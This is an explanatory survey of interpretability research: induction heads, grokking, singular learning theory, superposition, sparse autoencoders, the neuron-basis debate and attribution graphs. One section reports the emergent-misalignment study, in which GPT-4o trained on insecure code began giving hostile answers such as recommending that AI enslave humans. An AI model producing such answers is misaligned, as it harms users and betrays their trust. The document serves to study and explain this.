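An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early on and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. This takes two attention heads, which are units that draw information from selected earlier tokens. The first, in an early layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The second, in a later layer, uses the new "Mrs" to find a token with that mark and copies it. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

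To detect the change, the team compared each model's error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. A model that uses earlier text well should do better on the later token. For roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, the advantage was below 0.15 nats, meaning the model typically gave the right token at most 1.16 times as much probability at the later position. By about 5 billion tokens, the advantage had risen to 0.4 nats, or 1.5 times as much probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of many sizes. The team also gave the models random tokens repeated in the same order and checked which tokens each head attended to. Heads that attended to the right tokens appeared during the same period. Models with only one layer, which can't chain two heads together, showed neither change.

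The new ability made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two changes could coincide without one causing the other, so Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads to let one head do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The team also switched off induction heads in small trained models. In those with only attention layers, this removed almost all the advantage at later positions. They had no such test for the largest models and only about 15 saved versions of each, so some other change during the same period could have produced both the heads and most of the improvement.

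Later studies helped explain the change. Barez and colleagues report that, in controlled settings, many heads develop gradually and their contributions add up to a sharp jump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that heads in the first layer reduced the error by themselves early in training but had stopped doing so by the end, so someone who examined only the finished network would have missed that stage.

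Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, came closer to an exact solution. They gave a simplified two-layer transformer a list of items with labels, then repeated one item and asked for its label. If 100 numbers describe each item, this network has 280,000 weights. The team proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments only three of these mattered, so three numbers can describe a sudden change in hundreds of thousands of weights. Each corresponds to one step of the method: linking labels to items, finding the right label, and copying it. The time until the induction head formed grew with the square of the list's length, so doubling the list made it take about four times as long. The proof requires weights that start at zero and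 data with no structure beyond the task, unlike ordinary language.

### Whether more training means more tangle

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network becomes harder to describe the longer it trains. It studied small transformers learning modular arithmetic. These networks first memorise their training examples and generalise much later.

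Nobody can compute the description length of a network, but the size of a compressed file is an upper limit on it. Compressing the weights directly doesn't work well, because they contain a lot of random detail from the starting values and the training process. DeMoss and colleagues first removed much of this detail by rounding the weights and replacing whole tables of them with simpler approximations, while checking that the error on the training data changed by less than a fixed tolerance. They then compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file-compression program, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with direct compression.

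Measured this way, complexity rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. The networks fitted their training data within a few hundred steps but, in the example DeMoss and colleagues describe, didn't generalise until about step 100,000. Longer training greatly simplified networks when combined with weight decay or similar pressure towards simpler weights, but without that pressure complexity stayed high.

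The team's training method penalised one form of complexity directly, so part of the fall in complexity is unsurprising. The main tolerance was also loose, typically allowing the simplified network to give the right answer only about a third of the probability that the original gave it. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, but a cruder version of the measure, which only rounded the weights, did not show it in some networks trained with weight decay alone.

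Falling complexity doesn't guarantee that people can read the result, because a small file can still hold a tangled computation, as pseudorandom generators show. For modular addition, though, people can read the general method, since Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as positions on dials. Language models train under quite different conditions, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings about grokking apply to them.

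### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, has a different measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. It roughly measures how tightly the data constrain the weights.

The café neuron shows the idea. With varied bills, the error rises whichever way the two weights move from 4 and 2. The settings whose error is below some small limit form an oval around that point, and halving the limit halves the oval's area. If the data hold only the first bill, any two prices that make one pastry and two coffees cost $8 fit perfectly. The settings below the limit now form a strip along a line, and halving the limit shrinks its area by only about 29 percent, because the strip gets narrower but not shorter. In general, for small limits,

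size of the region ∝ (limit)^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the coefficient. It is 1 for the oval and ½ for the strip. For ordinary statistical models it is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much lower, because many changes to the weights make no difference to the output. To estimate it, researchers nudge the weights at random around their trained values and measure how much the error rises.

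The coefficient matters because of a theorem of Watanabe's about Bayesian learning, in which one weighs up all possible settings of the weights by how well they fit the data. With n examples, the favoured solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × error + λ × log n.

Suppose solution B has an error 0.01 lower than solution A but a coefficient 10 higher. Bayesian learning then favors A up to about 9,100 examples and B beyond that, so a steady increase in data can produce an abrupt switch. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, but some evidence supports the hypothesis that it behaves similarly.

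Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights. Plateaus in the coefficient divided training into five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned common longer sequences. The induction circuit formed over the next two stages. The team found these stages without specifying in advance what the model might learn, but they worked out what had happened in each one afterwards.

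More recent work has extended the measure in several directions:

- *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves a link between the coefficient and description length.
- *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact values for some shallow networks and finds that the estimated coefficient tracks the start of generalisation.
- *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent learning to find cheese in a maze-like world, whose mistakes fall in steps as the coefficient rises in steps.

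Barez and colleagues also describe a 2025 study that estimated the coefficient for individual attention heads and so found a previously undocumented circuit, which handles tokens that often occur together but not side by side. Most of this work concerns small networks, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that related methods have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter language model.

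*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) used the theory to make predictions before training. Wang and Murfet trained networks to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but left out every string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((". A network could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On the strings left out, the original networks averaged 31 percent accuracy, which means most had learned to count.

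Wang and Murfet calculated which training examples would raise the coefficient of the nesting method and so make it less favoured. These were strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both methods reject such strings, so the examples didn't directly indicate which method to use. But when Wang and Murfet added more of them and trained 100 new networks, average accuracy on the strings left out fell to 0.4 percent, and all 100 networks had learned to count.

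The researchers designed a second set of examples to make counting less favoured, and accuracy rose to 50 percent, as predicted. However, the examples had lowered the nesting method's coefficient instead of raising counting's, so the predicted reason was wrong. Even so, the result is much stronger evidence than fitting a curve to known events, because the theory could have failed.

### Prospects for a general theory

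Simon and colleagues want to combine results like these into a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. It would describe large-scale quantities such as the total error, without following every weight. Part of it already works. Engineers can choose the learning rate for a large network by testing small ones, using a theoretical rule for scaling the updates with the network's width. For some training methods that use all the data at every step, a fairly simple equation closely describes the path that realistic networks take.

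Simon and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that good researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without success. They reply that highly capable networks are recent, that there is far more to measure than before, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. The second is that the networks theorists can handle are primitive next to language models. They accept that language models will be difficult, but think that theories of the parts are useful in the meantime. These replies justify continuing the work more than they show that it will succeed. Nobody can yet calculate from first principles how fast error will fall as a realistic network grows, though people can measure the trend and extend it.

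A third objection is that learning mechanics would focus too closely on small details to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what matters. Simon and colleagues largely agree, and leave questions about that behaviour to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and to a "psychology" of models. So even a complete learning mechanics might predict a model's error exactly without showing whether the model deceives its users.

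### A surprise explained afterwards

The discovery of emergent misalignment shows that training can surprise the people who run it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

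The flawed code wasn't enough to cause this. When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had almost no such effect. Training on secure code had none. Apparently the model had learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly write bad code, as well as the habit of writing it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a team at OpenAI looked for what had changed inside a model that became misaligned after extra training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. By comparing activations before and after the extra training, they found features that had become more active. In ordinary text, the most important one responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters.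 Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activations made its answers harmful, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations made that model's answers less harmful. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code also removed the misalignment in the team's tests.

This is a good explanation of what changed inside the model, because the team altered the suspected cause and saw the effect change. It is a less complete explanation of training, because it doesn't establish why the updates strengthened a general persona instead of teaching the model only to write bad code. Strengthening something the model already had may have been the smaller change.

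The explanation has since become useful for prediction. Barez and colleagues report that persona features can indicate whether further training will leave a model misaligned. In related work, researchers extracted directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice or flattery. Before training a model on new data, they could measure how strongly the data pointed in a trait's direction and flag data likely to produce that trait.

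Other forecasts work within limits. Researchers can predict a language model's overall error before training it. One method uses small models to forecast whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have a particular ability. Another estimates how often a model will give a rare harmful answer across a thousand times as many queries as the researchers tested. But Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs was found in hindsight. Researchers first learned what had formed, then worked out how to measure it and measured it in earlier versions of the network. Barez and colleagues know of no case in which the local learning coefficient predicted a transition before it happened.

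Explaining a known result is easier than forecasting one, partly because researchers already know where to look. Betley and colleagues had already found the harmful answers, so OpenAI's team could search for features that had changed. Forecasters have to start from a list of things to watch for, and before 2025 few people would have thought to check whether training on bad code had made a model malicious.

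## Reading single neurons and features in large models

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining networks that do a single task. A language model does thousands, so most people who study one start with the smaller question of whether its parts mean anything to humans. Researchers first hoped that single neurons would, but then mostly gave up on them and looked for meaning in patterns spread over many neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case against single neurons, argued that giving up on them had been a mistake.

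### The neuron that responded to cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a 2014 network that Google built to recognise objects in photographs. Some of its neurons are easy to interpret. *Curve Detectors*, a 2020 article, describes a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. To check whether these neurons also respond to anything unrelated, the researchers looked at photographs that activated them to different degrees. The weak responses were to things like edges and angles, which the researchers regard as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. They concluded that any unrelated response would have to be rare.

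Other neurons fitted no such description. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described one, 4e:55, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make a network harder to explain neuron by neuron, because a high activation in 4e:55 doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

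The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activation. Two neurons could store three features like this, if their activations can be negative:

| Feature in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Bread | −1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it activates equally for a cat and a car. But a neuron in the next layer can detect cats by computing 0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2. The result is about 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car or bread, so replacing negative results with zero leaves a nonzero output only for the cat.

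The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. If a picture contains both a cat and a car, the activations add up to 1 and 0, and the cat detector gives only 0.5. If it contains all three things, the activations cancel and none of the detectors respond. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and it works better with more neurons. Two patterns chosen at random across 1,000 neurons typically interfere by only about 0.03, so there is room for far more than 1,000 features.

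If networks do this, we are unlikely to learn much by reading single neurons. Any features that seldom occur together could share neurons, and the network could have combined them in a huge number of almost equally good ways. Knowing that cats and cars share a neuron would therefore tell us next to nothing about what the network does with either.

### Labelling neurons by machine

Language models also have too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200. In 2023 Steven Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used a newer model, GPT-4, to inspect them. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text marked with the neuron's activation at every token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation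 between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect explanation and about 0 for a useless one.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on the word "Titanic", 6 on both "voyage" and "steamship", and 0 on three other words. The explanation "mentions of the Titanic" predicts high activation on the first word and none on the other five. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.68, although many people would call the explanation decent.

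About 1.7 percent of the neurons passed the team's threshold of 0.7, at which an explanation accounts for about half of the variance in the activations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls this the team's most generous measure because the test included passages chosen for activating the neuron strongly. With randomly chosen passages alone, only about 0.2 percent passed. He recalls an equally bleak result from Anthropic in the same year. A rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

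A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is meaningless. GPT-4 may have missed a simple pattern, or described it correctly and then predicted the neuron's activations poorly.

### Dictionaries of features

If superposition is the cause of the trouble, it makes sense to look for the overlapping patterns themselves. Sparse autoencoders, the tool that turned up the "toxic persona" feature, do this. The dictionary usually holds far more patterns than there are neurons. An autoencoder takes the activations x from one place in the model, computes a strength fᵢ for each pattern dᵢ in its dictionary, and adds up the patterns in proportion to their strengths. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce

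‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty on the strengths, which can't be negative, and λ sets how large the penalty is. The solution with the lowest total usually uses few patterns at a time.

In the two-neuron example, a cat gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with one entry per neuron would rebuild them using those same values as strengths, with a penalty of 1.37λ. A single entry for the cat pattern rebuilds them with a strength of 1 and a penalty of 1λ, so training favours that entry. The entry has no label, so a person or a language model has to work out its meaning afterwards from the inputs that activate it. The penalty can also lead training to combine two things in one entry. If pictures often contain a cat and a car together, a single entry for the pair has a penalty of 1λ, while two separate entries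 have a penalty of 2λ.

Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic found features in a model with 512 neurons, including one for God. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that the following year the company announced millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers boosted this feature, the model worked the bridge into its answers even when it was irrelevant. With a strong enough boost, according to *i am the golden gate bridge*, the model described itself as the bridge. Boosting a feature that responded to scam emails could get the model to write them.

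These experiments are better evidence than a label alone, because when the researchers changed the feature, the behaviour changed as expected from its label. They show that a person can understand some of what is in a large commercial model. They don't show how much, and Anthropic said that mapping features wasn't enough to explain all of the model's computations. The model could list every London borough, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

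Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed the effect of what the dictionaries leave out in terms of training computation. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the real activations at a single layer of a language model, the model's predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought that most papers obscured this by reporting the error on a linear scale. A rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 is a far bigger setback for a language model than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last reductions in error take the most computation. To follow a whole computation, researchers would also need autoencoders at several layers, and the losses in performance could add up.

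The dictionaries aren't stable either. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. The resulting dictionaries had about 131,000 features each and shared only around 30 percent of them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an overview from September 2026, says that different teams' maps of the same model also differed, and that many features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection.

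An unstable dictionary can still be useful, just as two maps can divide a city into different districts and both be accurate. But it is hard to believe that a dictionary lists the model's own concepts if most of its entries depend on a random seed. Autoencoders have also found plausible features in networks with random weights, and simpler tools have often beaten them at practical tasks. By 2026 many researchers had lost confidence in autoencoders, which made these researchers more open to an argument for going back to neurons.

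### The case that networks are already clean

Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026. He had looked again at the pictures that activate neuron 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and asked what single feature they might share. His answer was a V shape, like that of a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes reduce its activation.

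People can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact, so "V shape" might be a story made to fit. The pool tables and snails make this less likely, because the V-shape reading makes predictions about pictures that contain neither cats nor cars, and those predictions could have failed. The evidence would be stronger still if somebody had chosen the test pictures before looking at the results. Cammarata first wrote that the neuron was "not a cat and car neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to concede that it does still detect cats and cars, and to make clear that the V shape is the feature they share.

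Cammarata's main explanation for mixed neurons is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then, as training continues, to related things. One neuron in a language model began as a detector for the letter pair "iy". Later it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters aren't adjacent. The letter pair and the phrase look unrelated in the finished neuron, but versions of the model saved earlier in training show the step that connects them. Another neuron, in one of the most advanced language models, responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words.

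Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about a network that is short of neurons. Under superposition, the network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, after changing its design in ways that help deep layers learn. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a bigger network had several for particular kinds, but he didn't find neurons that combined unrelated things. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network had been interpretable. In a redesigned version with the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret.

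Cammarata also takes back the example that introduced superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from that combination. On a second look, nothing in the network does this, and he knows of no other published circuit that does.

This is a strong case about the later layers of one image network, if other people agree with his judgement of what is easy to interpret. It is weaker for the early layers, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the orientations covered by the known ones. These detectors are understandable, but they weren't apparent in any single neuron.

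### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from audits done with modern AI tools. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 study, he estimates that about 70 percent have one main meaning. The other audit, which he calls preliminary, counted neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba.

Each neuron in a language model has a fixed pattern, which it multiplies by its activation and adds to the model's running calculation. In many recent models the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and a negative activation subtracts the pattern. The positive and negative sides are called the neuron's poles, and each can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and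 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

News reports compare the 90 percent figure with the 1.7 percent figure from 2023, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, points out that the two aren't directly comparable.

| | OpenAI study, 2023 | Cammarata's sample | Cammarata's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Test | Explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
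| Share that passes | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. With 90 percent of poles having one main job, only about 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole if a neuron's two poles were independent. A neuron with a different job at each pole would have two jobs in all.

The bigger difference is that the 2023 study tested whether a short explanation could predict a neuron's activations, including weak ones, while the audits test whether the neuron has one main job. The invented Titanic neuron fails the first test with a score of 0.68, but it would pass the second because voyages and steamships are related to the Titanic. In his notes on thresholds, Cammarata describes a similar real neuron. It activates weakly on stories of other voyages and the technology of the period, and he doesn't count these activations against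 it.

The two GPT-2 XL figures are easier to compare because both are for the same network. The margin of error for a sample of 500 is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 1.7 to 70 percent. Some of the rise presumably comes from better tools and some from the easier test, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Other researchers have shown how much the definition matters. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that breaks a neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups similar ones together. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of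 this method found an average of about five meanings per neuron. The method can separate, for instance, a neuron's response to causes from its response to prepositions. By contrast, *polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of a culture that has separate words for gates for people and gates for vehicles. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" might seem to have two unrelated meanings.

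Cammarata largely accepts that the number depends on such choices. He included it because early readers felt lost without one, and he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters far more. If the things are related, people can learn the relation and treat the neuron as a group of connected meanings. This is a fair reply, but a chain of small steps can connect almost anything to anything. Without a rule for when two things count as related, it is hard to say what evidence would refute recursive generalization.

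### Tests with fewer judgement calls

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, had a more basic complaint that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata had himself called the essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November and reported experiments on another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

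Tigges and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than the essay does. They grouped the cases where a neuron matters by which other parts of the model it works with, and called each group a mode. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, but they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They then had AI agents describe each neuron tested, and checked the descriptions in several ways. Given a description, another model could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. That test was fairly easy, because the alternatives were random passages, most of which would be unrelated to the neuron. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and substitute activations predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the repairable damage, though only where the neuron was strongly active. The agents could also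 write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the description were vague or wrong.

The focus on strong activations would be a serious weakness if the weak ones mattered to the model. To find out, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at every step, and the model's error rose by only 2.9 percent. Within three weeks, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar test on 23 models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divides most of its neurons into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, plus one shared block that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the shared block untouched. Counting it, their test kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent.

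The results for other models were mixed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the error within the same limit fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An account of how a large model handles one token may therefore have to mention hundreds of thousands of neurons. This doesn't show that the neurons are hard to read, and inneratom-ai's own test of the 90 percent figure is still to come.

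In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely as the next word. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

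This result supports Cammarata's claim that many neurons appear to mix concepts because people look at them in the wrong way. It doesn't show that each neuron represents only one concept, since a neuron could contribute one concept to one answer and an unrelated concept to another. But for understanding how a model produced a particular answer, it matters more that the neuron's contribution to that answer is clear.

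These experiments answer part of Potts's complaint, because other people can repeat them and have begun to. The other part is that the underlying problems are no easier, and whether that is true depends on how much of a model readable neurons can explain.

### What labelled parts show about the whole

The parts of networks that people can interpret are evidence against one version of claim 4, that humans could not understand an explanation even if they had one. If networks worked mainly with concepts foreign to humans, most attempts to label their neurons should fail, no matter how good the tools. The labels researchers have found are sometimes strange but rarely incomprehensible. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative. Few people would have thought to look for this concept, but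 it is easy to understand once described.

A neuron without a label may represent a concept that is merely unfamiliar to the researcher. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds that part of a model tracks the entropy of a physical system. The examples that activate it would seem unrelated to the researcher, though a physicist might recognise the concept. The evidence is incomplete, however, because concepts that nobody can translate would be the ones that stay unlabelled. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so 2 to 4 percent of its poles is 65,000 to 130,000.

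Labels also leave out how the network combines its neurons' outputs. The four-neuron network that detects when exactly one of two inputs is 1 has an exact label for every neuron. Neuron D, for example, computes x + y − 1, with negative results replaced by zero, and its weight in the final total is −2. If somebody changed that weight to 1, every label would still be correct, but the total when both inputs are 1 would be 3 instead of 0. That is above the threshold of 0.5, so the network would wrongly output 1.

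Nanda's second objection is that understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Large models have far more connections than neurons, and Qwen3-32B has more than a trillion pairs of neurons, too many for anyone to check by hand.

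Goodfire's own research gives a less fanciful reason to look at combinations of neurons. *The world inside neural networks* describes days of the week and months of the year as points on loops in a model's activations, and years as points on a smooth curve. The modular addition network similarly uses positions on a dial. Almost all of its neurons follow a simple formula, but each position depends on many neurons together, so a person who read the formulas one at a time might not notice the dial. The neurons in all these audits are also only part of a language model. A full set of neuron labels would leave out induction heads, which are made of attention heads.

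Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, but he argues that a network gets easier to understand as more of it is explained. As in a crossword, each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. He suggests that understanding a whole network may even be easier than picking out one vague property such as deception, which probably depends on many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for. He thinks neurons often act more like gates than nouns, and Hyperdimensional quotes him asking what a neuron "lets through and what it keeps out". Answering that question means studying the connections, so he and Nanda disagree more about how hard the remaining work will be than about what it is. Cammarata's most hopeful conclusion is that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, though he calls this highly speculative.

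Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center is much less hopeful. He wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is a judgement that depends on a demanding standard of understanding. It and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because a neuron's main function is a small part of what there is to know about it. In the 432-weight network that finds the second-largest number, for example, Hilton's colleagues worked out what five of the 16 neurons compute but still couldn't deduce from the weights how often the network would be right. Cammarata has replied to this kind of criticism that some people have taken his claims too far, and that he never offered a full solution.

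Labels can be useful before anyone has a full solution. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that extra training had put into a model. Shone and Dunlap then examined models that had supposedly "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

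## Tracing whole computations in deployed language models

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a language model gets from a particular question to a particular answer, which even a complete set of labels for the model's parts wouldn't show. They tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company was selling at the time. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that are active while the model processes one prompt. Arrows show how much each feature contributes to other features and to the answer.

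### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) kept the model's attention layers but replaced its neurons with features that are easier to label. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which they trained to reproduce the neurons' output from the same input using few features at a time. Each feature takes input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

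Swapping the neurons for these features gives a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. The best one for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections for all the transcoder's errors. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node. Researchers can see its effects but can't interpret it or trace where it came from. They also freeze the attention, so that each token draws on earlier tokens exactly as it did in the original run. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because of the corrections.

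With attention frozen, the contributions to a feature simply add up. Each contribution is the strength of the source feature multiplied by a weight. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for naming a capital has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1, and an error node contributes −1. The total is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, and the "Austin" feature activates if this is above its threshold. (The numbers are invented, but the features are real.)

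Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning procedure keeps the nodes that most influence the answer, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For the Dallas prompt, this leaves a readable chain in which Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. Dallas also connects directly to Austin.

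The graph describes the copy, so the researchers check the graph by changing features in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't have produced the capital of California.

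### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition allows a more exact test, because the researchers can chart how each feature responds to all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Without these charts, using only examples of ordinary text, they mislabelled several features. For example, they thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responds only to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

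Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any working. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses two parallel paths. On the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would have given the same result, so the approximate path doesn't have to be very accurate.

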